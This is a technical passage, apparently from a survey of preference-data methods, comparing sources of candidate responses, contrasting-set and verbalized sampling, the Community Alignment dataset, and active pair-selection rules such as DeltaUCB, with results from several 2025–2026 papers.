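For Llama 2, selecting from five responses per model raised the two-model result from 14.1% to 16.2%. Selection explains about two points of the eight-point gap, and the source of the responses probably explains most of the rest. Mixing two models made little difference in itself. With selection, two-model pairs scored slightly higher than pairs from either model alone for Llama 2, and scored between them for the other policies.

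The exception is the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which did slightly better with Gemma-2-9B's responses than with its own, and clearly better with those of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from its own family. This is probably because even the best of five responses from such a small model is often poor. Model size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did best with its own responses. GPT-4o-mini judged all of these comparisons.

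The paper proposes a measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, to explain the results:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the starting policy. The value is high when one response is much better than the other but they otherwise differ little. For Llama 2, the policy's own pairs had an average value four times that of the two-model pairs.

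Across training sets, the measure correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. But for the 1-billion-parameter model, the measure was twice as high for the policy's own pairs as for pairs from Llama-3-8B, even though the Llama-3-8B pairs trained a better policy.

The measure can also undervalue variety. A pair containing a six-week plan and an equally good concrete exercise gets a value near zero because neither response has a higher reward. Yet raters' choices between the two would show which kind of advice people want. The measure is better suited to filtering pairs when a developer already trusts the reward model. Using it to select pairs from the two-model sets, instead of choosing those with the widest difference in reward, raised the win rate by 0.6 points for Llama 2 and 2.8 points for Llama 3.2.

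### When the source gives away the answer

Always preferring the stronger model's response can make the policy worse. *DCRM* trained Llama 2 on pairs in which Gemma's response was always labelled as chosen and Mistral's as rejected. The win rate, without adjustment for length, fell from 10.4% before training to 9.0%. Of the ten tokens whose frequency increased most, five were parts of emojis, and most of the rest were formatting marks, such as those for bold text. Gemma used these more than Mistral did, so the policy had apparently learned Gemma's formatting. Labels from a reward model reduce the problem but don't remove it, since about 70% of the chosen responses still came from Gemma.

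The consequences can be more serious in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts and used them to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then tested whether harmful requests could get past the models' safeguards. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of 100 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

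The safest models were trained only on their own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and worst. Models trained on pairs from a pool of six or eleven models were the next safest, although a reward model chose those pairs too. The least safe models were trained on pairs that compared an outside response with one of the policy's own. The outside response came from GPT-4o, a larger model, or the original dataset, where people had preferred it to another response. The order was the same across the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

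Wang and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, far too quickly for the model to have learned much about safety. A simple linear classifier could also easily tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The model can therefore lower its loss by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning to refuse harmful requests. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between how easily the classifier separated the responses and how often attacks succeeded.

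On general tasks, the source hardly mattered. Llama-3.1-8B had an average score between 0.56 and 0.58 in every case. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that mixtures of models improve general performance. The tasks were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which could easily miss differences in the quality of open-ended answers.

Other evidence suggests that outside responses can help at the right stage of training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) divides preference training into two stages. More diverse data makes training more efficient in the early stage, while response quality matters more in the later stage. The paper proposes a test that uses samples from the policy and an outside source to determine which stage the policy has reached. The policy's stage could explain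 why Llama 3.2 benefited from other models' responses, although the *DCRM* researchers did not test this.

### When to mix sources

For DPO on a policy that already writes good responses, the policy's own samples should make up most of the data. If they are too similar, varying the system prompt is a sensible next step because it takes little effort and doesn't introduce another model's style. For safety prompts, Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason to use only the policy's own responses.

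Sampling from another model is more useful when the policy is weak or rarely produces a kind of response that people want. In that case, it is safer to take both responses in a pair from the other model than to pair one of its responses with one from the policy. If a dataset does pair responses from different sources, each source should supply both chosen and rejected responses. A developer can check this by counting how often each source wins. When one source wins 90% of its comparisons, a policy can fit most of those labels just by imitating that source's style.

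A separate reward model benefits more from a mixture, since it has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. The reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback correctly predicted an average of 66.8% of human choices across four datasets, compared with 60.1% for the best of the smaller open models they tested on all four. But it was also larger than those models and had more detailed labels, so the variety of sources may not explain much of the difference. The mixture should still include responses from the current policy, because the reward model will score those during training.

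Before adding a model to the pool, a developer can give the new model and the policy the same few dozen prompts, sample about ten responses to each prompt from both, and sort the responses by main idea. If nearly all of the new model's answers to the public-speaking question also recommend practice, the model will mostly add another style, which is another confounder.

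## Asking one model for a set of contrasting responses

A model that answers the public-speaking question with "practise" nearly every time can usually give the other advice too. A developer can often get that advice by asking for several different responses in one request. This doesn't require a second model or a list of personas. It also lets the model make each response different from the earlier ones, which it can't do when responses are sampled separately.

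### Why a set written together varies more

When a developer draws four responses separately, each depends only on the prompt $x$, and the probability of the set is the product

$$\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x)\,\pi(y_4 \mid x)$$

When the model writes all four in one text, each response also depends on the earlier ones:

$$\pi(y_1 \mid x')\,\pi(y_2 \mid x', y_1)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x', y_1, y_2)\,\pi(y_4 \mid x', y_1, y_2, y_3)$$

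Here $x'$ is the prompt plus a request for responses that differ. If the model follows the request, a first response about practice makes another one about practice less likely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls this negatively correlated sampling.

The policy from the earlier example recommends practice 70% of the time and an exercise 4% of the time. If it never repeated a kind of answer within a set but kept the remaining kinds in their old proportions, the chance that the next response is an exercise would rise from 4% to 13% once it had recommended practice. An exercise would then appear in about 65% of sets of four, compared with 15% for four separate draws. Reaching 65% with separate draws would take about 25 of them.

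Real models don't follow such a rule exactly, but separate calls can fail to show much of what a model can write. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests with prompts where every option should have come up equally often. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. On some prompts the gap between the options' scores exceeded 14, so the odds were more than a million to one, too lopsided for a higher temperature to even out.

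### Three ways to ask

The simplest way is a single prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues ask for four responses "that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each. For the public-speaking question, a model might write:

- "Tell stories that matter to you. People remember a speaker who sounds like nobody else."
- "Good speakers get promoted. Take a course your employer recognises, and rehearse the talks your job depends on."
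- "Ask an older relative or a teacher to listen to you, and volunteer to read at your place of worship."
- "Fear fades with repeated exposure. Speak to small groups first, and rate your anxiety each time."

A developer can also ask for one response at a time within a conversation. If the model first recommends practice, the developer writes "give a different answer" and perhaps gets the exercise with the recording, then asks again and gets reassurance. Each response can be as long as an ordinary one, but the calls have to run in sequence. A later response may also refer to an earlier one, for example by beginning "If practice hasn't helped", which would puzzle a rater who never saw the first response.

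*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name, which asks a model for several responses and the probability of each. The model might return practice at 0.45, a plan at 0.20, reassurance at 0.15, an exercise at 0.12 and a blunt tip at 0.08. The developer can instead ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which would favour the blunt tip and advice that isn't on this list. The model writes these numbers as text, so they needn't match its actual probability of giving each response when asked for only one.

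### What 15,000 people preferred

The main evidence on contrasting sets in preference data comes from a study that Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta first released in 2025. They began by comparing the values expressed in models' ordinary answers with the values people prefer.

They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, evidence, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, diversity, a say in decisions). The four answers in the public-speaking set lean, in order, towards self-expression, survival, traditional and secular-rational values.

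The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, including one about public speaking and stage fright. For each prompt, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated short responses with different perspectives on some value dimension. The researchers picked three by hand, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced, and added the model's default response as a fourth. For 70% of the prompts, the responses varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. For the rest, they varied on gender roles or individualism.

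The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one response to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of these values. In every country, most people fell near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The countries closely resembled one another, so the disagreement was mostly between people in the same country.

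The team then gave the same prompts to 21 models, sampling 20 responses to each at a temperature of 1. A judge model based on GPT-4o decided where each response fell relative to the balanced one; on the hand-picked responses, it was right 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of human preference scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

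The 59% figure comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every choice of the default response, so it does not show how many people dislike what models normally write. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among the four options would give 25%. The default usually expressed the same values as one of the other options, so people with those values had two responses to choose from. Including the default choices moved preferences towards self-expression, but many people in every country remained on the survival side.

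The exclusion also leaves the average American participant with scores based on only five or six choices in total across the two dimensions, whereas each model's scores average over all the relevant prompts. Some of the variation between people is therefore noise, and the 41% is a rough figure.

### Coverage of values

For candidate sets, it matters more how often four responses include each value. When sampled at a temperature of 1, the average model gave at least one traditional response in 15% of sets and at least one survival response in 30%. With the single-prompt request, the same models' coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. The request doesn't name these values, and coverage of the other two did not fall.

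Raising the temperature was no substitute for asking for contrasting responses. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0 and at one between 0 and 1, and coverage of values did not rise steadily with temperature. Choosing tokens more randomly produced different sentences that expressed much the same values.

The gains are too large to come from spreading the same responses more evenly across sets. If a kind of response has probability $p$, four separate draws give a coverage of $1-(1-p)^4$. Avoiding repeats without changing $p$ can raise coverage to at most $4p$ or 100%, whichever is lower. The ratio between the two coverages is greatest at $p = 1/4$, where coverage would rise from 68% to 100%, a factor of 1.46. Avoiding repeats alone could therefore have raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most 22%. The request must also have made traditional responses much more common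 than in the model's ordinary output.

One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four separate draws, GPT-4o always began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for a contrasting set, it wrote two responses that welcomed the break and two that nudged the user towards the task. The request doesn't always produce contrast, however. Qwen2.5-72B's four responses all favoured a chat or a break.

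### A training test on PRISM

Zhang, Milli and colleagues next tested whether contrasting sets help a model learn preferences. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier public dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 models, often about values. They used only the first prompt of each conversation, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and compared three sources of candidate responses:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled separately at a temperature of 1
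- the 21 models in PRISM, also sampled separately at a temperature of 1
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, asked for a contrasting set

For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge chose the response in every set that best expressed it. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards that value by four methods. Prompt steering puts ten prompts and their chosen responses into the system prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. The other two methods train the fine-tuned model further with either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and compares them.

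The win rate is how often the judge found more of the intended value in the steered model's response than in the original model's, so 50% means no change. These are averages over the two model sizes and the three methods that involve fine-tuning:

| Value | One model, separate draws | 21 models, separate draws | One model, contrasting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
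| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

All 24 fine-tuned models did better with contrasting sets than with either alternative. The paper describes a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which fits most of the results, but five of the six models trained on secular-rational values stayed below 70%. Prompt steering benefited less. With the 8-billion-parameter model and survival values, it reached 43% with contrasting sets and 49% with the 21 models, so it failed to move the model in the intended direction in either case.

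The GRPO comparison is flawed because the researchers set the penalty for drifting from the starting model separately for each case. They often needed a heavier penalty with separately drawn responses, since some models trained on these otherwise learned to refuse or to answer almost everything with "no". A heavier penalty also keeps the win rate closer to 50%. But contrasting sets still did better where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, with a penalty of 0.1 in both cases, GRPO on the smaller model reached a win rate of 51% with separate draws from one model and 83% with contrasting sets.

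Zhang, Milli and colleagues deliberately used the same judge to label the training data and score the results. They wanted to know whether a model can learn a given set of preferences from the candidates available, and the judge's preferences serve that purpose as well as anyone's, even where the judge misjudges a value. That is a good reason to use one judge to compare the three sources, but it doesn't establish that people would notice the same change in the trained models, and a model could win by copying cues that only the judge rewards. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge agreed with them 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second.

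The researchers regard the failure of separate draws as the stronger result. If a model can't learn two such broad dimensions of values from a dataset, the dataset probably has gaps elsewhere too. The success of contrasting sets on these dimensions is weaker evidence that such sets would help with other preferences.

### The Community Alignment dataset

After these tests, the team used contrasting sets to collect preferences from people. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses at each turn of a two- to four-turn conversation. The team told them to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

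Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the candidates. In the first turn, three came from a request for a contrasting set and the fourth was a default response. In later turns, all four came from a contrasting set. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how far people disagree about the same responses. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, which can help separate preferences about a response's values from preferences about its style.

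The dataset isn't a representative sample of public opinion. All the instructions were in English, and annotators needed some English to take part. The full sample was also more educated than the team intended. The team built smaller subsets with 2,215 people that balance age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but not education.

### Experiments with verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, but didn't use it to collect preferences. Their argument for it assumes a model that always gives its most typical response. If a developer requests one joke, such a model gives the same joke on every call, but a request for five gives a list of five jokes, even though the list is also the same every time. If the developer also requests probabilities, the list can reflect how common each answer was in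 the text the model first learned from. Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities for the names of US states, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in a large training corpus.

Raters who see the whole set don't need the probabilities, so asking for them helps candidate generation only if it makes the responses more varied than asking for a plain list does.

In the paper's experiments on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as separate requests on a measure of variety in meaning. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, so nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, the averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly all the gain came from adding the probabilities.

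Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the variety that preference training had removed. On poems, a 70-billion-parameter model had a diversity score of 45% before post-training. After DPO, the score was 11% with separate requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Changing the temperature and asking for probabilities had separate effects, and combining them gave the best balance of quality and diversity.

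The experiment closest to preference training used synthetic maths questions. The team generated 1,000 questions with each method, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the solutions. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% without fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions from separate requests, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. The models were trained to imitate the solutions, and the paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

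Later results are less favourable to the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did no better than a plain request for all the answers. The paper measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model listed, with the request either in the user's prompt or in the system prompt:

| Request | Llama 8B, 20 answers | Llama 8B, 100 answers | GPT-4o, 20 answers | GPT-4o, 100 answers |
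|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt, plain | 67% | 92% | 67% | 93% |
| User's prompt, with probabilities | 67% | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| System prompt, plain | 55% | 83% | 55% | 76% |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 60% | 89% | 56% | 78% |

The last row is the original form of verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities helped a little when the request was in the system prompt and hurt GPT-4o when it was in the user's prompt. The request's position mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. But these questions have short factual answers, and the original paper's clearest gains over plain lists were in longer texts such as stories and poems.

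*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that prompting does not recover all of the variety lost in post-training. Its method restores part of a model's network to the state it was in before post-training. When every model compared received the same verbalized sampling prompt, the partly restored ones still gave the most varied answers. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports poor results from simply adding such prompts to a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

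### Short and exaggerated responses

Responses that share one output may be shorter than ordinary ones. In the procrastination examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were shorter in a contrasting set, but GPT-4o's were slightly longer. In Community Alignment, the model was told to keep the default response short, which reduces the chance that people chose or rejected it for its length. But a developer can't learn much from a dataset of short responses about who would want a six-week plan. A developer who needs long candidates could first ask for four one-line approaches, then have the model write out each one in a separate call.

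Asking for a set of responses can also lower their quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that responses got worse when they requested too many at once, and they used five per request for most tasks. Plain lists and the standard form of verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models. In the larger models, quality held steady or improved when the model reasoned before writing the set or wrote several sets during a conversation.

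Caricature is a more serious problem for preference data. In one of its contrasting responses to the procrastinating user, Llama described itself as "someone who values productivity". A reader who shares that value may still dislike being told about it, so a rejection could be a reaction to the announcement rather than the value. Such phrases can also remain after training. After prompt steering with contrasting sets towards secular-rational values, the smaller Llama model called itself a critical thinker twice in one answer about organic food. A judge model checking for secular-rational values might well reward that, which could account for some of the gain in the training test.

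For Community Alignment, the researchers told the model to leave out such openings and to make each response understandable on its own. A developer who uses contrasting sets should copy both instructions and shuffle the responses before raters see them, in case the model tends to write its usual answer first.

### Responses the policy would rarely give

The policy writes all the contrasting responses, but training on each one leaves out the request for contrast and the other responses in the set. As with persona instructions, a response that the policy would almost never give when asked for just one may therefore affect training much like a response from another model.

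The training test doesn't show how much this matters. DPO worked well with contrasting sets, but it always followed supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which would already have made similar responses more probable. The safest reading is that the two stages work together. A developer who plans to use DPO alone can compare the probability per token of each contrasting response with that of ordinary draws, given only the user's question. If the contrasting responses are far less probable, the developer should first fine-tune briefly on the chosen ones.

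It also makes sense to keep at least one ordinary draw in each set, as Community Alignment does in the first turn. Training starts from the policy's usual answer, so raters need to be able to choose it, and in the survey they often did. Ordinary draws are better for questions with only one correct answer, because asking for contrasting answers is more likely to produce errors than useful alternatives.

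## Choosing which candidates the raters compare

Developers can easily generate more candidates, but raters need time to read each one, so it makes sense to generate many and show raters only a few. Bai and colleagues did this with their batches of 16 responses. The pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* generates 30 responses to each prompt and collects a judgement on two.

Choosing poorly which candidates to show can waste the variety in the larger set. If a reward model underrates responses with concrete exercises and the developer shows raters only the responses it scores highest, the raters never get the chance to correct the error.

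### Pairs, best-of-four choices and rankings

A rater can choose between two responses, pick the best of four, or rank a whole set. The information formula for pairs extends to all three formats. When a rater picks the best of several responses, the information about a feature's weight is the variance of that feature across the responses, counting each response in proportion to its chance of winning. If the responses are about equally likely to win and the feature has variance $s^2$ in the policy's output, one choice among $K$ responses gives on average

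$$I_K = s^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Ranking $K$ responses amounts to picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, so a ranking's information is the sum of the information from each pick, from the choice among all $K$ down to the choice between the last 2.

| Format | Worth this many separate pairs | Responses to read | Comparisons to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best of four | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
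| Ranking of four | 3.8 | 4 | up to 5 |
| Ranking of nine | 12.3 | 9 | up to 19 |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 12 separate comparisons. This is consistent with the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset.

Rankings are by far the most efficient format if raters spend most of their time reading, since ranking nine responses gives 12 times the information of a pair for 4.5 times the reading. Separate pairs are better if raters spend most of their time deciding, because each comparison in a ranking of nine gives about two-thirds as much information as comparing a fresh pair. These figures also depend on raters being as careful about seventh place as about first, which is doubtful.

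Asking raters to pick the best of four responses is worthwhile mainly when prompts are long. It gives 1.5 times the information of a pair but doubles the number of responses to read, so it is more efficient only if reading the prompt takes longer than reading two responses. That is usually true of summarization, for which Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons this way. A set of four is also more likely to contain a rare kind of response. If the policy gives an exercise 4% of the time, 15% of sets of four include one, compared with 8% of pairs. The drawback for DPO is that the rater doesn't rank the other three responses, so the developer has to choose the rejected one some other way.

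### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A similar calculation helps with dividing a budget between prompts and comparisons. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much people value some feature on average, but its value differs between prompts with standard deviation $\tau$. With $N$ prompts and $m$ separate comparisons on each, every one carrying information $I$, the variance of the estimate is roughly

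$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{1}{mI}\right)$$

Extra comparisons on the same prompt shrink only the second term, whereas extra prompts shrink both. If new prompts took no effort, one comparison per prompt would always be best. If reading a new prompt takes as much effort as $c$ comparisons, the best number per prompt is

$$m = \frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c}{I}}$$

With $I = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, this gives four or five comparisons per prompt when $\tau$ is 0.5, and about two when $\tau$ is 1. More of the budget should therefore go to new prompts when people's preferences depend more on the prompt.

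The experiments in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also suggest that judging more responses per prompt helps little. A method in which a judge model scored all 30 responses to each of about 61,000 prompts did no better than one that needed two scores per prompt. Scoring four responses and pairing the best with one of the others did about as well as scoring a random pair. But these comparisons kept the prompts fixed and let the number of scores vary, so they don't directly test how best to use a fixed number of scores.

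### Selection rules applied to six candidates

Suppose a developer has six answers to the public-speaking question and can afford to have raters compare two of them. A reward model gives each answer an estimated score and a margin within which the true score probably lies:

| Candidate | Estimated score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A. Six-week plan | 2.0 | ±0.3 |
| B. Advice to practise | 1.9 | ±0.2 |
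| C. Recording exercise | 1.6 | ±0.9 |
| D. Reassurance | 1.4 | ±0.6 |
| E. Blunt tip | 0.2 | ±1.3 |
| F. Plan that breaks off in week four | −2.0 | ±0.3 |

*ActiveUltraFeedback* computes the margins with 20 small networks that all take the output of one frozen reward model as input. The 20 outputs are averaged to give the estimate, and the margin is one or two times their standard deviation. After every batch of 64 prompts, the pipeline retrains the small networks on the new labels. The margins are small for kinds of response on which the networks give similar outputs and large for kinds with few labels.

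These are the main rules. For simplicity, the margin for a pair is the sum of the two responses' margins.

- **Random pair.** Draw any two candidates. Each of the 15 possible pairs is equally likely.
- **Best against worst.** Take the highest and lowest estimates, which gives A and F.
- **Best against random.** Take A and draw its opponent from the other five.
- **Smallest gap.** Take the two closest estimates, which gives A and B, 0.1 apart.
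- **Most uncertain pair.** For each pair, work out the highest and lowest plausible probability that the first response wins, and take the pair with the widest range. For C and E, the difference lies between −0.8 and 3.6, so the probability could be anything from 31% to 97%. No other pair has a range as wide.
- **Unsettled near-tie.** Subtract the estimated gap from the pair's margin and take the highest result. C and D have a margin of 1.5 and a gap of 0.2, which gives 1.3. A and B are closer together, but their margin is only 0.5, so they get 0.4.
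- **Double Thompson sampling.** Draw a random value for each candidate from within its margin and take the highest. Then redraw all the values until a different candidate comes out on top. About 94% of the time this gives two of A, B and C, and it never selects E or F.
- **Largest plausible gap.** Subtract the bottom of one response's range from the top of another's, and take the pair with the largest difference. C could be as good as 2.5 and F as bad as −2.3, a gap of 4.8. This beats the 4.6 for A and F. The rule's name is DeltaUCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound.

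To choose between C and D, the rater has to decide whether an exercise is more useful than reassurance, and the estimates imply a 55% chance that the exercise wins. A rater comparing A and F only has to notice that one plan is unfinished, and the complete plan has an estimated 98% chance of winning.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* is the broadest recent comparison of these rules. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the researchers collected one response from each of 30 models, and each rule selected one pair. The judge model, Qwen3 235B, scored the responses from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and the response with the higher average in each pair was labeled as chosen. Nearly 15% of pairs tied when the scores were whole numbers, so the researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

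They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset in two ways. In one, they trained it as a policy with DPO and averaged its gains on four tests of maths, instruction-following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. In the other, they trained it as a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model ranks the right response first. The untrained model scored 0.506 on the four tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

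| Rule | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best against random, from four | 4.7 | 3.8 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Fixed large and small model | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
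| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For DPO, selection rules that produced a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses did far better than other rules. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, and it did worse than random selection. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DeltaUCB gave a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs.

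The exact figures for DeltaUCB probably overstate its gains. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average gains were +0.101 for the policy and +0.282 for the reward model. The reward model's gain is hardly above the result from the single run with random pairs. On three other sets of prompts, DeltaUCB's reward models beat those from random pairs by 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably have a small advantage. The advantage for DPO is much larger than the variation between seeds. DeltaUCB also roughly matched best against worst while needing a fifteenth as many scores.

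The savings are only in labels. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, and selecting the pairs took 32. A developer who gets labels from a cheap judge model may therefore save little.

### Why the same model pair came first and last

The fixed pair in the table tests the delta learning hypothesis, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* credits to Geng and colleagues (2025). The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Their method takes one response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and always labels the larger model's response as chosen, so it needs no judge. Developers have used it to train the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

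It gave the best DPO result and by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, since every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model can fit these labels by learning to recognise the larger model's writing, which doesn't help it compare responses from two similar models or from models it has never seen. A policy can benefit from the same shortcut, because most smaller models improve by writing more like a 32-billion-parameter model.

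The DPO result also depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. The fixed pair raised the score by 0.316 on that test, but by an average of 0.077 on the other three. A rule similar to DeltaUCB had a slightly higher average gain on those three, 0.083. That rule draws a random value for each response, as in Thompson sampling, but pairs the highest-valued response with the lowest-valued one.

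The ranking also changes with the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two variants of DPO with different loss functions, the fixed pair did worse than random pairs (+0.098 against +0.123, and +0.145 against +0.166). DeltaUCB was only just ahead of random selection, at +0.126 and +0.175. Random pairs needed a large dataset to do this well, and selection still helped when there were fewer pairs. When IPO was used with the most uncertain pairs, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 76% to almost zero.

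### Why an obvious pair can still be useful

Pairs with wide gaps can work well in DPO even when the winner is predictable, because DPO trains the policy on each pair, and the policy may not yet reflect a preference that is obvious to the judge. The information formula gives such pairs little value because it measures how precisely raters' choices determine the weights of features.

When DPO begins, the policy is identical to the starting model, so its implied reward difference is zero for every pair and it predicts a 50% chance that raters prefer either response. The average correction from a pair is proportional to the true probability minus the predicted one. For the exercise and the reassurance, that difference is 0.55 − 0.50, or 0.05. For the complete plan and the broken one, it is 0.48, nearly ten times as large. A near-tie pushes the policy one way almost as often as the other, so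 most of the pushes cancel out. As the policy learns to separate the obvious pairs, their corrections shrink toward those of the near-ties.

This gives weak models a use that the information formula doesn't account for, since selection can't create a wide gap in quality if all the candidates are good. The researchers varied the pool of models but kept the rule that pairs the candidate with the highest random draw with the one with the lowest. The gain from DPO was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.017 with only the 15 largest, and 0.073 with only the 15 smallest. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 0.090, and this pool needed only a third as many responses as the full one.

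### Selecting from a single policy

The results are less encouraging when all the candidates come from the model being trained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with an active method in online DPO, using the same number of labels for both. The four models trained had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

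The active method first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the lowest average log-probability, a sign that its predictions are uncertain. It then takes the pairs for those prompts whose two responses differ most in the policy's own implied reward.

This did not consistently increase how often the trained policy beat the starting model. When a strong reward model was the judge, policies from both methods won roughly 50% to 60% of comparisons. The result held when judge models from the GPT-5 family labelled the pairs. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

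Two differences from *ActiveUltraFeedback* probably explain much of this. Responses from one policy vary less in quality than responses from 30 models, so fewer pairs have a wide quality gap, as was also true in the pool of large models. The active method also measures the gap with the policy's own implied reward. If the policy already separates two responses clearly and the judge agrees with its ranking, training on that pair changes the policy little. DeltaUCB uses a separate reward model, so it can find pairs that differ widely in quality but that the policy doesn't yet distinguish. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and acknowledge that others might do better.

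Their active method did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model. With a small reward model as the judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general tests by an average of 12 percentage points on the harmlessness task, while active selection lowered it by 0.4 points. The results of random selection varied widely between runs because some collapsed. Some of the damaged policies still won over 90% of comparisons when scored by the reward model used to train them, so a developer who tracks only win rate could miss the collapse. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for stronger base models.

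### When near-ties are worth a rater's time

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for close comparisons and propose the unsettled near-tie rule from the list. Their goal is a reward model that puts every pair in the right order. If the plausible range for a pair's reward difference lies entirely above zero, the order is already clear, and another label would only refine the size of the gap. A rater's time is better spent on pairs whose range still includes zero. Their score for a pair is

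$$D - |\hat{\Delta}|$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimated reward difference and $D$ is its margin, which they calculate for the pair as a whole.

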